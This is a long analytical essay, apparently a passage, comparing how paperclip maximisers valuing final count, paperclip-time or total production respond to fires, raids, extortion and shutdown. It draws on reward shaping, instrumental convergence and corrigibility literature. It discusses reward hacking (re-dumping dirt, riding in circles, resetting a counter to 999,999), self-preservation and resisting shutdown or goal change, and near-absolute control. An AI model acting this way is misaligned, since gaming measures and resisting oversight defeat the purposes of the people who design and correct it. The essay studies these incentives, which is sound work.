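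An agent can count a single interruption as a loss without discounting. Under the overtaking criterion, which Ord discusses, one history is better than another if its running total stays ahead from some time on. After a fire from which the agent fully recovers, the running total remains kD behind for ever, so the history without the fire is better. Ord's own method uses the hyperreal numbers, which extend the ordinary numbers with infinite and infinitely small ones. If an everlasting paperclip is worth the infinite number ω, one that appears a period late is worth ω − 1, and the fire again reduces the total by exactly kD.

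Reinforcement learning has a similar refinement called bias optimality. *Average-Reward Reinforcement Learning for Multichain MDPs* (2026) describes it as a way to choose among policies that share the best long-run average, by comparing their rewards before they settle into that average. A paperclip maximiser that used bias optimality would try to prevent a temporary loss if doing so did not lower its long-run average.

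The overtaking criterion can't rank every pair of histories. Suppose one agent has 2, 0, 2, 0, … paperclips in successive periods and another has 1, 2, 0, 2, 0, …. Their running totals are 2, 2, 4, 4, … and 1, 3, 3, 5, …, so the lead changes every period and the criterion ranks neither history above the other. Ord cites proofs that a ranking must either leave some pairs unranked or depend on the axiom of choice if it counts every improvement at a single moment and is indifferent to the order of finitely many moments. The axiom of choice is a mathematical assumption which implies that a complete ranking of this kind exists but doesn't specify one.

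Even where these methods rank the histories, a temporary loss counts for very little against a permanent gain. Suppose a fire would destroy a million paperclips for a million years, but the agent would afterwards have one more everlasting paperclip than it would otherwise have had. The loss is a trillion paperclip-years, which the extra paperclip makes up in a trillion years. From then on, the total is always higher than it would have been without the fire, so the agent would let the fire burn.

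## The view that making paperclips matters, not having them

An agent that maximises the total number of paperclips ever made would let the same fire burn even if it gained no extra paperclip by doing so, because the destroyed ones still count towards the total.

People judge a lot of work by how much it produces, even if doing so may sound perverse in this case. A bakery that has sold every loaf has had a good year, even if its shelves are empty on 31 December. Counting production makes sense for goods that people use up, and office paperclips are arguably among them, since they tend to disappear. It also avoids the question, which the other two objectives raise, of when a paperclip has to exist and for how long. The agent still needs a horizon or a discount factor to keep its total finite.

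### Who makes the paperclips, and how

The production total includes every paperclip, no matter who makes it or how. But somebody who says that making paperclips matters could mean that an agent values only the paperclips it makes itself (its own production). Similarly, a climber who wants to reach a summit wouldn't be satisfied if a helicopter took her there or a friend climbed the mountain for her. Suppose the agent could turn a reel of wire into 600 paperclips and a rival could turn it into 1,000. The agent would give the rival the wire if it wanted to maximise the production total, but would keep the wire if it wanted to maximise its own production.

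This goal requires a boundary between the agent and everything else. Factories would make nearly all the paperclips, so the agent would presumably count what its machines make. But then it has no obvious reason to exclude what a company makes on its orders. Bostrom points out that artificial minds are easy to copy. The agent would therefore also need to know whether a copy's paperclips count as its own. If they don't, it might compete with its copies for wire.

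Somebody could also mean that it matters how a thing is made. A potter may care about shaping each bowl by hand, and a factory owner may refuse to use stolen materials. *Maximization and the Act of Choice* (1997), by the economist Amartya Sen, draws a distinction that fits these cases. It separates culmination outcomes, which include only the final result, from comprehensive outcomes, which also include the process that led to it. Sen's example is a guest at a garden party who would be delighted if the host led him to the most comfortable chair, but who won't rush to take it himself. The culmination outcome is the same if he ends up in that chair either way, but the comprehensive outcomes differ. The guest isn't being inconsistent, and Sen argues that a suitably general account of maximising can include preferences like his.

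Sen was writing about acts of choice, including who does the choosing, but his distinction also applies to manufacturing. Two histories could have the same number of paperclips made, destroyed and in existence in every period, and therefore the same final count, paperclip-time and production total. If the agent bought its wire in one and stole it in the other, most people would think the theft matters. The best argument for valuing the manner of production is that an evaluation based only on these numbers leaves out something people ordinarily care about.

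### When the agent gains from destruction

Destroying the agent's paperclips makes no difference to the production total if the agent has more metal than it can ever use. If metal is scarce, destroying them can raise the total.

Suppose the agent has enough metal for 100 paperclips, can make ten per period and has 50 periods left. Melting old paperclips takes no machine time but loses a tenth of their metal. If the agent never melts any, it runs out of metal after ten periods and its machines stand idle for the other 40. By melting them, it can keep its machines running for all 50 periods. The table compares the results.

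| | Made | Melted | Left at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent never melts its paperclips | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| Agent melts them to keep its machines running | 500 | about 444 | about 56 |

By repeatedly melting its paperclips and making new ones, the agent produces five times as many in total but ends up with little more than half as many. With unlimited time, the same metal could yield up to 100 + 90 + 81 + … = 1,000 paperclips. A fire that reduced the paperclips to usable metal would save the agent from having to melt them. The agent would still protect its paperclips from somebody who wanted to launch them into space, but only for their metal, as it would protect a reel of wire.

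An agent that values making paperclips might produce a world with very few of them. If straightening a paperclip destroys it and bending it back creates a new one, a machine needs only one piece of wire to keep making paperclips. The agent would do best to use most of its other material for more machines and the energy to run them. It would also prefer flimsy paperclips that are quick to straighten, whereas an agent that values the total time paperclips exist would use extra resources to make them last. An agent that wants to have paperclips would eventually replace the factories in Bostrom's scenario with paperclips, but an agent that values production would have no reason to do so.

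Designers could decide not to count a paperclip made from the metal of an earlier one. The agent would then gain nothing by melting its paperclips, but it still wouldn't lose anything if somebody else did.

### Vacuum cleaners, bicycles and a game

Russell and Norvig (1995) warn of this kind of behaviour in *Intelligent Agents*, a chapter of their AI textbook. They imagine an agent that vacuums a floor and suggest judging it by the amount of dirt it cleans up in an eight-hour shift, but add in a footnote that a clever agent would bring in a load of dirt each morning and quickly clean it up again. The owner wants a clean floor, but weighing dirt is easier than determining how clean a floor is.

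In a later classroom version, from the lecture slides *Rational Agents*, the machine dumps out the dirt it has collected and sucks it up again. This is closer to the case of the agent with scarce metal, because the machine can repeat this indefinitely with one bag of dirt. The slides recommend that designers express the measure in terms of the environment, not the agent. One example deducts 50 points for each dirty room and one point for each move.

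That advice must be more specific to help with paperclips. The number of paperclips ever made, by anyone, is also a fact about the environment, but an agent can raise it by melting paperclips and remaking them. Deducting points for dirty rooms works because the score depends on the condition of the rooms, not on how often somebody cleans them.

The vacuum cleaner also fails only by the standard of its owner, who wanted a clean floor but measured something else. If an agent values making paperclips for its own sake, melting them down and remaking them doesn't defeat any further purpose.

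Reinforcement learning researchers have run into the same problem in practice. An agent may take a very long time to reach a distant goal by trial and error, so researchers often add smaller rewards along the way, which is called reward shaping. Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, wanted an agent to learn to balance a bicycle and ride it to a goal. In their first experiments, they rewarded the agent for riding towards the goal but did not punish it for riding away. It rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around the starting point.

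*Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999) is the standard analysis of such reward cycles. Klassen's (2016) lecture slides on the paper include a simple version of the bicycle problem. The agent loses 1 for each step and gains 100 for reaching the goal. If the designers add a bonus of 3 for each step towards the goal, the agent gains 2 for a step forward and still loses 1 for a step back. It gains 1 every time it goes forward and back again, so without a time limit or discounting it can gain more by repeating this than by finishing the journey.

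*Shaping* (Parr, 2024) describes a soccer robot that is rewarded for getting the ball as well as for scoring. The robot may "vibrate" against the ball, touching it again and again without trying to score, because the designers reward it for getting the ball and let it undo that with little or no penalty. Counting paperclips made but not paperclips destroyed has the same effect.

*Universal Paperclips*, a 2017 browser game by Frank Lantz in which the player is a paperclip-making AI, probably also counts production. At the start, the player has to sell paperclips to pay for wire and machines. The player still unlocks upgrades at fixed numbers of paperclips, such as 2,000, according to the fan-written Universal Paperclips Wiki. This would make little sense if the game counted only unsold stock. *Machine Learning Simulator*, an adaptation in which the player makes machine-learning models instead,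 provides less direct evidence. It labels its main counter "total models produced" and shows unused models separately. If the adaptation changed only the words, the main number in the original is also a production total.

However, the player can't ignore the existing stock. Later in the game, building a factory takes 100 million paperclips and building a space probe takes 100 quadrillion. Leaving Earth takes five octillion, and the wiki advises players to recycle most of their solar farms and batteries to get enough paperclips back. In one ending, the player dismantles the probes, drones, factories and finally the AI's own processors and memory to recover the last paperclips and wire. Recovered wire can be made into new paperclips, which would raise a production total, but recovered paperclips wouldn't raise it unless the game counted them twice. Scrapping everything at the end is closer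 to what an agent would do if it valued the final count.

### Charging for each paperclip destroyed

The obvious way to stop the agent from melting and remaking its paperclips is to subtract one from the total whenever a paperclip ceases to exist. Melting a paperclip then costs one and remaking it earns one, so the agent gains nothing. In the notation used earlier, it now maximises

(p_1 − d_1) + (p_2 − d_2) + … + (p_T − d_T)

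But each bracket is just the change in the number that exist, N_t − N_(t−1), so the sum is

(N_1 − N_0) + (N_2 − N_1) + … + (N_T − N_(T−1)) = N_T − N_0

Every count between the first and the last appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so these cancel, leaving the final count minus N_0. The agent can't change N_0, so it ranks histories exactly as an agent that maximises the final count would.

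A penalty for destroyed paperclips, meant to correct the goal of maximising total production, replaces it with the goal of maximising the final count. The agent no longer gains by melting paperclips to reuse their metal for new ones. But like any agent with this goal, it would still melt them to build machinery that would increase the final count, and it would ignore an early fire if it could replace the lost paperclips.

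The charge has to be exactly one. Suppose the designers subtract c for each paperclip destroyed. The total is then

(1 − c) × production total + c × (N_T − N_0)

If the penalty for each destroyed paperclip is half a point, the agent still gains half a point whenever it melts a paperclip and remakes it without losing any metal. If the penalty is two points, the production total has a negative weight. A paperclip is then worth 1 point if it survives and −1 if it is destroyed, so the agent wouldn't make one that was more likely than not to be destroyed. It would turn 100 paperclips into a machine only if the machine made more than 200, assuming that those survived and the machine had no scrap value.

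The designers would also have to penalise the agent for every paperclip lost, including those lost to fire and rust. If they penalised it only for paperclips it melted itself, it could leave them where somebody else was likely to melt them and then collect the metal.

### Discounting the repaired total

The cancellation is no longer complete when the agent discounts. If it multiplies the change in period t by γ^t, the sum becomes

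γ(N_1 − N_0) + γ²(N_2 − N_1) + … + γ^T(N_T − N_(T−1))

= γ^T N_T + (1 − γ)(γN_1 + γ²N_2 + … + γ^(T−1)N_(T−1)) − γN_0

The result is a mixture of the final count and discounted paperclip-time, minus a constant. For example, if the discount factor is 0.9 and the agent makes a paperclip in period 1 and melts it in period 2, it gains 0.9 for making it and loses only 0.81 for melting it, because the loss comes later. The remaining 0.09 is the reward for the paperclip existing at the end of period 1. The agent would have done better to leave the paperclip alone and avoid the loss, so this isn't another reward cycle.

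How much each part of the mixture matters depends on the discount factor. With no discounting, history B from the first example scores higher than history A, 6 to 2. With a factor of 0.9, B still scores higher, about 4.4 to 3.2. With a factor of 0.8, A scores higher, about 3.9 to 3.1, because its ten paperclips existed early and the eight losses came late.

If there is no horizon and the number of paperclips stays bounded, γ^T N_T shrinks to zero as T grows. Apart from the constant, the agent then maximises 1 − γ times discounted paperclip-time, which ranks histories in the same order as discounted paperclip-time.

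### The connection with reward shaping

Ng and colleagues' solution to reward cycles has nearly the same form as the charge for destruction. The designers choose a potential function, written Φ, which gives each state a number. When the agent moves from state s to state s′, it receives an extra reward of

γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Ng and colleagues proved that adding such a reward does not change which policies are best. Any other extra reward may change them, except one that rescales the original rewards, unless the designers can assume more about the environment. Without discounting, the extra rewards add up to zero whenever the agent returns to an earlier state, which is Parr's rule for avoiding cycles. In Klassen's bicycle problem, the potential rises by 3 with each step towards the goal. The agent still gains 2 for a step forward but now loses 4 for a step back, so it loses 2 by going forward and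 back again, as it did before the designers added the bonus.

If the potential is the number of paperclips and there is no discounting, the extra reward is N_t − N_(t−1), the number made minus the number destroyed. The theorem implies that such a reward has no effect on what the agent should do. This seems to conflict with the repaired objective, which consists only of that reward and gives the agent a definite goal.

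Klassen notes that without discounting, the final state must have a potential of zero. For the paperclip agent, this would mean deducting all the remaining paperclips at the horizon. The total would then be −N_0 whatever the agent did, so it would have no reason to prefer one action to another. The repaired objective leaves out this last deduction, so N_T remains in the total and the agent maximises it.

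With discounting, the shaping reward is γN_t − N_(t−1), but the repaired objective gives the agent N_t − N_(t−1), which is higher by (1 − γ)N_t. The agent therefore receives a small extra reward in every period for each paperclip that exists, which explains the paperclip-time in the mixture. Parr mentions that designers who use shaping sometimes omit the discount. This also rewards the agent for staying in states with a high potential.

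The theorem also shows the risk of rewarding production just to help an agent learn. Suppose the designers want a high final count but give the agent a small bonus for every paperclip it makes. In the example with scarce metal, melting and remaking paperclips raises production by 400 and lowers the final count by about 44, so the agent will do it if the bonus is worth more than about a ninth of a final paperclip. If the agent can't melt its paperclips, the same bonus does no harm in this example.

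### What the charge leaves out

Subtracting destroyed paperclips from the number made helps designers who wanted to have paperclips but chose the wrong measure. It does little for an agent that values its own production, because the result is the change in the stock, which is the same whoever makes the paperclips. If a rival makes 1,000 paperclips from the agent's wire, this total rises by 1,000 even though the agent made none of them.

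The designers could count only the paperclips that the agent makes itself and subtract one whenever one of those is destroyed. The same cancellation then leaves the number of paperclips made by the agent that exist at the horizon, minus any that existed at the start. The agent's goal is still to have paperclips, but only ones with a certain origin, much as a collector might want to own pots by a particular potter. The climber's goal was different, because she would still have climbed the summit even if a landslide destroyed it a year later. An agent that values its own making of paperclips in this way would have no reason to subtract one when a paperclip is destroyed.

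A penalty for destroyed paperclips also fails to account for how the paperclips were made. Suppose the agent steals enough wire for 100 paperclips, makes them and then melts them all down. With the penalty, its total is zero, the same as if it had done nothing, even though it stole the wire. The designers could add a separate penalty for theft, but they would have to do the same for every other feature of the process that mattered.

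An agent that cares about how paperclips are made might avoid melting and remaking them even without a penalty for destroying them. If it values skilled work that supplies the world with paperclips, making them only to melt them doesn't count, just as digging a hole and refilling it doesn't count as laying foundations. But if it values the skilled bending of wire for its own sake, it would keep straightening and rebending the same paperclip until its time horizon.

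## How the three objectives respond to the same threats

Suppose three paperclip maximisers each have a factory that can make ten paperclips per period for ten periods. One values the final count, one values paperclip-time and one values the production total. Each starts with no paperclips and counts its stock at the end of every period. Raiders will arrive just before one of these counts and clear out the whole stock, including that period's ten paperclips. Each maximiser knows when the raiders are coming, but can stop them only by standing guard for the whole period, during which it makes no paperclips.

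### A raid on the stock

In case 1, the raid comes in period 5, the agent has unlimited wire, and the raiders take the paperclips away for good. In case 2, the raid also comes in period 5, but the agent has wire for only 50 paperclips, and the raiders straighten the paperclips and leave the wire behind. Case 3 is the same as case 2, except that the raid comes in period 10.

| | Final count | Paperclip-time | Production total |
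|---|---|---|---|
| Case 1, guarded | 90 | 490 | 90 |
| Case 1, unguarded | 50 | 250 | 100 |
| Case 2, guarded | 50 | 390 | 50 |
| Case 2, unguarded | 50 | 250 | 100 |
| Case 3, guarded | 50 | 400 | 50 |
| Case 3, unguarded | 0 | 350 | 50 |

If the agent guards its stock in case 1, the number of paperclips rises to 40, stays there for one period and then rises to 90. If it doesn't, the number drops from 40 to zero and then rises only to 50. The first two agents therefore guard. The agent that values production keeps its factory running and lets the raiders in, because guarding would mean making ten fewer paperclips.

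In case 2, an agent that doesn't guard uses the last of its wire in period 5. The raiders turn all 50 paperclips back into wire, and the agent remakes them over the next five periods. It has 50 at the end whether it guards or not, so the agent that values the final count has no preference. If guarding cost it even one paperclip, it would choose to replace its stock instead. The agent that values paperclip-time guards, because the raid would leave it with fewer paperclips for several periods. For the agent that values production, the raid is good news, since it can use the same wire twice. (This assumes that the agent can't straighten paperclips itself. If it could, it would reach a total of 100 without the raiders.)

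In case 3, the agent ran out of wire in period 5, so it gives up nothing by standing guard in period 10, and it has no time left to replace destroyed paperclips. The agent that values the final count didn't mind the raid in period 5, but it would now lose everything, so it guards. The agent that values paperclip-time also guards, although it would lose only one count of 50, an eighth of its total. The raid makes no difference to the third agent, because it has already made all the paperclips it can.

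Now suppose that the raid in case 1 is only probable. An agent that doesn't guard and is lucky ends up with 100 paperclips and 550 paperclip-periods. If q is the probability of a raid, the expected results without a guard are

final count: 100 − 50q

paperclip-time: 550 − 300q

Guarding guarantees a last count of 90 and a sum of 490 over all the counts, so both agents guard if q is above 0.2. They share this threshold because the losses from guarding and from a raid last equally long. Guarding leaves the agent ten paperclips short at each of the last six counts, and a raid leaves it 50 short at the same counts, so the ratio is one to five whether the agent values only the last count or all of them.

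In case 2, guarding delays ten paperclips by one period, which loses 10 paperclip-periods, while a raid loses 150. The agent that values paperclip-time therefore guards if the probability of a raid is above 1/15, or about seven per cent. The agent that values the final count is indifferent at any probability. In case 3, guarding sacrifices nothing, so both of these agents guard if there is any chance of a raid. The agent that values production gains nothing by guarding its stock in any of the three cases.

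The first two agents therefore agree about guarding the paperclips when the loss would be permanent, but can disagree when they could replace what was lost. Their ability to replace it depends on the time left as well as the supply of wire. This comparison covers only a single raid. The two agents would still disagree over the choice, described earlier, between a small early fire and a large late one.

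### When the agent melts its own paperclips

Suppose there are no raiders and wire is unlimited. The agent can melt 20 paperclips to build a machine that makes five more per period, starting immediately. After the machine has run for n periods, the agent's stock differs from what it would have been by

5n − 20

The machine breaks even on the final count after four periods and is a gain after that. It takes seven periods to break even on paperclip-time, because the agent is 15, 10 and 5 paperclips short at the first three counts, level at the fourth, and 5, 10 and 15 ahead at the next three. The production total is already five higher after the first period, because melting paperclips doesn't reduce it.

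Over ten periods, the agent first has 20 paperclips at the start of period 3. The agent that values paperclip-time gains from building the machine only then. Building it raises the total from 550 to 570, but waiting one more period would only break even. The agent that values the final count would still gain by building it as late as the start of period 6, and the agent that values production would still gain in period 10.

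A raid that the agent can't stop makes melting more attractive. At the start of period 5 in case 1, the agent has 40 paperclips it is about to lose. If the raiders leave machinery alone, it can melt 20 of them without lowering any count, because those paperclips wouldn't have lasted until the next one. Melting them raises its final count from 50 to 75 and its paperclip-time from 250 to 325. Even the two agents that want to have paperclips would then destroy some of their own just before the raid.

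### When the factory or the agent is the target

So far the raiders have left the factory alone. Suppose instead that they might wreck it in period 5, after it has made that period's ten paperclips, and that the agent can't rebuild it. Wire is unlimited and, as before, an agent that guards loses one period of production. Each agent guards if the probability of a raid is above its value in the table.

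| What the raiders would destroy | Final count | Paperclip-time | Production total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paperclips only | 0.20 | 0.20 | never guards |
| Factory only | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Both | 0.10 | 0.13 | 0.20 |

The agent that values production ignores its warehouse, but it guards its factory as readily as the agent that values the final count, because each would make 50 fewer paperclips without the factory. The agent that values paperclip-time has the least reason to guard the factory, because paperclips made in later periods have less time to exist before the horizon.

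The same figures apply to an attack on the agent itself, provided nobody else would run the factory. The usual argument for self-preservation, which comes from the AI researcher Stephen Omohundro, includes this condition. As *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016) summarises it, a paperclip maximiser has a strong incentive to preserve itself if it predicts that the universe would contain fewer paperclips without it. If a better agent were ready to take over the factory, the maximiser would have a reason to step aside.

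Bostrom likewise says that an agent may value survival only as a means. He adds that because software is easy to copy, preserving one particular machine may matter little. It matters more that something with the same goal continues to exist.

How long the agent needs to survive also depends on its objective. In case 3, the wire runs out in period 5. If the agent that values production can't straighten its own paperclips back into wire, it has nothing left to do after that and would have no reason to resist being switched off. The other two agents still need to be running in period 10 to stop the raid.

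### Punishing the raiders

Besides guarding and replacing paperclips, an agent can respond to a raid by punishing the raiders. Suppose the raiders in case 1 surprise the agent in period 5 and will return in periods 8 and 10 unless it spends period 6 punishing them. The table covers the remaining five periods.

| | Final count | Paperclip-time | Production total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Punish in period 6 | 40 | 100 | 40 |
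| Guard in periods 8 and 10 | 30 | 110 | 30 |
| Ignore the raiders | 0 | 40 | 50 |

Each agent now responds differently. The one that values the final count punishes the raiders, because this takes one period while guarding takes two. The one that values paperclip-time prefers to guard, because it can spend that time later and have more paperclips in the meantime. The one that values production ignores the raiders.

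If the raiders were never coming back, an agent that punished them would lose a period of production and gain nothing. None of the three agents would do it, though a person in the same position might want to. This makes deterrence difficult, because raiders who understand the agent know that it won't carry out a threat to punish the last raid.

Bostrom suggests that an agent could make its commitments credible by adopting a final goal of honouring its earlier commitments and letting others verify that it has done so. A paperclip maximiser that did this would gain protection because it would no longer be purely a paperclip maximiser. It would carry out its threat even when doing so resulted in fewer paperclips.

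Gallow's *Instrumental Divergence* gives an example of how much an agent can lose if it can't commit itself in advance. The agent wants only paperclips, and receives two requests, first for 90 paperclips and then for one. The day before, people who can predict its choices perfectly gave it 100 paperclips if they foresaw that it would grant the second request. They tell it what they predicted only if it refuses the first request.

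Suppose the agent follows evidential decision theory, which recommends the act that the agent would be most glad to learn it had chosen. While it doesn't know the prediction, it would be glad to learn that it will hand over the single paperclip, because that would mean it had received the 100. Once it knows the prediction, handing over the paperclip only leaves it with one fewer. If the agent expects to make a fresh decision at each stage, it therefore gives up 90 paperclips to stay ignorant, then hands over one more, and ends up with nine. If it can make a plan and stick to it, it refuses to give up the 90, hands over the one and ends up with 99. Both agents have the same goal, so the objective alone doesn't determine how well an agent protects its paperclips.

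### Giving in to extortion

Someone could also threaten the paperclips to control the agent. In *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, Häggström (2021) imagines a more powerful AI kidnapping a paperclip maximiser and ordering it to adopt the goal of preserving ecosystems. If the maximiser refuses, the captor will smash it and destroy every paperclip it finds. If the maximiser obeys, the captor will build and maintain a heap of 10¹⁷ paperclips, the size of the Swedish mountain Kebnekaise. Häggström argues that the maximiser would compare the numbers of paperclips and promptly agree to change its goal.

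All three agents would have reason to agree, but different parts of the offer matter to them. The agent that values the final count and the one that values paperclip-time would both lose if the captor destroyed paperclips and gain if it maintained the heap. The agent that values production cares about neither, but would agree because the captor would make 10¹⁷ paperclips and because the agent could make no more itself if the captor smashed it.

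The agents differ more in how they respond to ransom demands. If the raiders in case 1 offered to stay away in return for some of the agent's paperclips, the first two agents would hand over any number below ten, because they would lose ten by guarding. The agent that values production would give nothing to protect its paperclips. But if the raiders threatened its factory, it would give them its entire stock to save even one period of production, because it loses nothing by giving away finished paperclips.

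Giving in may encourage the raiders to come back with another demand. An agent known never to give in might receive no demands, but it would have to keep refusing even when giving in would lose it less. Häggström says in a note that his captor's threat works on agents that follow evidential decision theory or causal decision theory, which judges an act by what it would bring about. The threat seems not to work on an agent that follows functional decision theory, a newer and more controversial approach developed partly so that agents could make themselves immune to this kind of blackmail. In this case, the agent's decision theory may matter more than which of the three objectives it has.

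### Instrumental convergence

Despite these differences, all three agents have reason to want wire, energy and working machines, as the instrumental convergence thesis predicts. Omohundro called such shared tendencies "basic AI drives" in 2008. Bostrom took up the idea but thought the word "drive" misleading, because it suggests a psychological pull. He points out that people don't normally have a drive to fill out their tax returns, although doing so helps them achieve many other goals.

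Bostrom treats defence as one use for resources, which could go into backup systems and perimeter defences, rather than as a separate convergent means. He also argues that an agent with a goal such as making paperclips would in many situations have reason to eliminate potential threats to itself and its goal system. All three agents could want a perimeter, but they would put different things inside it. The agent that values production would protect its machines and leave its finished paperclips outside, unless it needed their metal.

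Benson-Tilsen and Soares formalise part of the argument. Their agent lives in a universe of separate regions and cares only about the final state, like an agent that values the final count. They prove that if the agent is indifferent to a region whose resources would let it do better elsewhere, every optimal plan takes resources from that region. If the agent cares about the region to a limited extent, it still takes them when it would gain more elsewhere than the most it could lose there.

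In their simplest example, each region contains bits that are 0, 1 or burnt. The agent wants as many 1s as possible, but 1s count for more in some regions than in others. It can burn a bit to get a unit of energy, then use that energy to turn a 0 into a 1. If its only fuel is a 1 in a region where 1s count for less, it burns that 1 to create one where they count for more. If it also has a spare 0, it may burn that instead. A paperclip maximiser faces the same choice between using its own paperclips and using scrap metal.

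### What the critics dispute

Recent critics accept that certain means are useful for many goals but question what follows from this. Gallow distinguishes between what would be valuable for an agent to have and what it would be rational to pursue. Being a billionaire might help him achieve his ends, but he is unlikely to try to become one because it would take time and he might fail. The raid in case 1 is a simple example. A guarded warehouse is always safer, but if the probability of a raid is below 0.2, neither of the agents that want to have paperclips would guard it.

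Gallow then asks what a superintelligent agent would do if its desires were a random sample of all possible desires. In a single decision between two options, it would be equally likely to prefer either one. In more complicated decisions, he finds some biases towards options that leave less to chance, preserve the agent's desires or allow it more choices later. He finds no bias towards survival or gathering resources. His result is about agents whose goals are unknown. Since a paperclip maximiser's goal is known, the result doesn't conflict with the calculation that an agent would defend a factory it needed.

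Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separates three claims. The first is that something would help many agents to achieve their goals, the second that many agents would pursue it, and the third that they would pursue it far enough to disempower humanity permanently. He argues that the first doesn't establish the second, because agents usually have several goals. For example, money would help him achieve some of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness, the rule of law and other people's welfare. This is a good objection to predictions about agents in general, but it is much weaker for a paperclip maximiser, which by definition has no other values to hold it back. However, having a single goal doesn't establish the third claim, because whether disempowering people would produce more paperclips depends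 on the agent's situation.

Thorstad (2024) makes a similar point about Benson-Tilsen and Soares's model in an earlier paper, *What power-seeking theorems do not show*. The weight the agent gives each region is an assumption, and if its designers gave a high weight to the region where people live, the agent would prefer to move resources into it. Similarly, the model can't show whether an agent would strip its own warehouse for metal until somebody specifies how much the agent values the paperclips inside.

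Researchers also disagree about whether a rational agent would preserve its goal. Southan, Ward and Semler argue in *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* that it need not, because an agent that abandons its goal no longer has that goal and so is not failing to take the means to a goal it has. Häggström gives the familiar argument that a maximiser would preserve its goal, because it would judge any change of goal by its present one and usually expect the change to mean fewer paperclips. Häggström's argument is stronger if a paperclip maximiser is an agent that ranks all its options, including changing its goal, by expected paperclips. The timing problem may still show that an agent could drop its goal without being irrational, but an agent that did so when it expected fewer paperclips as a result would not have been maximising them.

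Sharadin, in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, argues that the thesis needs an account of what it means to "promote" a goal, and doubts that existing accounts can support the more alarming versions of the thesis. For the three agents here, promoting the goal means raising the expected final count, paperclip-time or production total, depending on the agent. These totals can move in different directions, as when raiders straighten the paperclips in case 2.

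*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) partly defends convergence. Tarsney treats an agent as more powerful if it can bring about a wider range of probabilities over outcomes. With some idealisation, an agent that survives can always do nothing, which leaves the world as if the agent had been destroyed. Survival therefore gives it at least as many possibilities as destruction, and usually more. But Tarsney also proves that no measure of power can both rank every pair of situations and predict what agents with unknown goals would choose. An agent that is easy to please mainly wants to avoid a few very bad outcomes, while one that is hard to please wants to make a few very good outcomes more likely.

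The three paperclip maximisers would likewise choose differently between a guard for the warehouse and a second factory. The agent that values production would take the factory, while the other two would compare the risk of a raid with the time left to make more paperclips. Tarsney expects instrumental convergence to predict more about agents that have a good chance of near-absolute power, because an agent that can bring about almost any outcome can satisfy almost any goal. All three agents would want that much control, and would probably resist anyone who tried to keep it from them. Convergence is a poorer guide to how each would respond to a threat to its finished paperclips, because two of the agents value those paperclips in themselves and the third values them at most as a source of metal.

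## Whether valuing states and valuing histories really differ

The agent that maximises the final count values only the final state, while the other two value histories. This difference seems to explain why they respond differently to a raid, but it depends partly on what a state includes. If states are described in enough detail, all three agents care only about the final one.

### Adding running totals

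So far, the state at the end of period t has included the number of paperclips, N_t. Suppose it also includes the number made so far, Q_t, and the paperclip-time so far, S_t. Both start at zero and change by simple rules:

Q_t = Q_(t−1) + p_t

S_t = S_(t−1) + N_t

A state with a record of the past added to it is an augmented state. Updating it requires only the previous augmented state and the events of the current period. Applying the rules T times gives

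Q_T = p_1 + p_2 + … + p_T

S_T = N_1 + N_2 + … + N_T

so the production total and paperclip-time are both functions of the final augmented state. The table follows histories A and B from the first worked example. Each bracket gives the number of paperclips in existence, the number made so far and the paperclip-time so far.

| | After period 1 | After period 2 | After period 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| History A | (10, 10, 10) | (10, 10, 20) | (2, 10, 22) |
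| History B | (0, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 0) | (6, 6, 6) |

The last column contains every total that the three agents compare, so none of them needs the earlier columns.

Engineers use the same device in optimal control, the mathematics of steering a system over time to get the best result. In a Mayer problem the objective depends only on the final state, in a Lagrange problem it adds up along the way, and a Bolza problem combines the two. The final count has the Mayer form, paperclip-time and the production total have the Lagrange form, and the discounted mixture that came from penalising the destruction of paperclips has the Bolza form. Including the running total in the state turns any of these into a Mayer problem. The conversion also works the other way, since the final count equals the starting stock plus all the changes in stock. An engineer can therefore choose whichever form makes the calculation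 easiest.

A theorist could go further and include in each state a list of all earlier states. Different histories would then always end in different states, so every utility function over histories would also be a function of the final state. Saying that an agent values only final states would therefore no longer rule out any of these utility functions.

### A counter in the world

However, Q_t, the number of paperclips made so far, may appear only in the theorist's description and not be recorded anywhere in the world. Suppose that in one history the agent makes 1,000 paperclips and melts them all, and in another it leaves the metal alone. Both histories end with the same lump of metal on the same shelf, so nobody who inspected the shelf could tell which had occurred. The augmented states differ only because the theorist wrote 1,000 in one and zero in the other. An agent that values production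 still prefers the first history, while an agent that values the final count is still indifferent between them.

The agent may not need the number either. If its utility is the production total, the paperclips it has already made add the same amount to every option, so it could lose its records and still make the same choices. It needs the record only if the value of another paperclip depends on how many came before. For example, an agent whose utility is the square root of the production total might have to choose between 100 more paperclips for certain and an even chance of 300 or none. If it has made none so far, it takes the 100, as in the earlier example. If it has already made 1,000, the expected utilities are about 33.2 for the certain 100 and 33.8 for the gamble, so it gambles.

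Designers could instead attach a physical counter to the factory that goes up by one whenever a paperclip leaves the machine, and give the agent the goal of making the reading as high as possible at the horizon. This goal depends only on the counter's final state. But if the agent can open the case and set the display to 999,999, it will probably do that instead of making paperclips, and then guard the counter rather than the factory. An agent that values production would gain nothing from changing the display and might lose a useful record.

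The goal of maximising the total number of paperclips ever made is equivalent to a goal about the final physical state only if that state includes a counter that always records the total accurately. An agent that values the counter's reading has a reason to make it inaccurate.

### The dispute over future states

This question matters to people who want to be able to switch an AI off. An AI is corrigible, in the narrow sense used in this debate, if it lets people shut it down or change its goals but does not try to cause the shutdown. Byrnes (2021), in *Consequentialism & corrigibility*, argued that researchers had made corrigibility harder by assuming that an AI would care only about future states. By his account, an agent with preferences over future states judges a course of action by how the world is after the agent has finished acting, typically long after. An agent with any other kind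 of preference can also consider what happens while it acts.

Byrnes illustrated this with a corrigible paperclip maximiser. The AI scores each plan on how well it fits the idea that "there will ultimately be lots of paperclips in the universe" and the idea that "the humans will remain in control", then combines the two scores, perhaps as a weighted average. He says the paperclip part can be turned into a ranking of future states, but the part about control cannot. A plan that disempowers people now and puts them back in charge much later scores well if the goal is for them to end up in control, but badly if they have to remain in control throughout.

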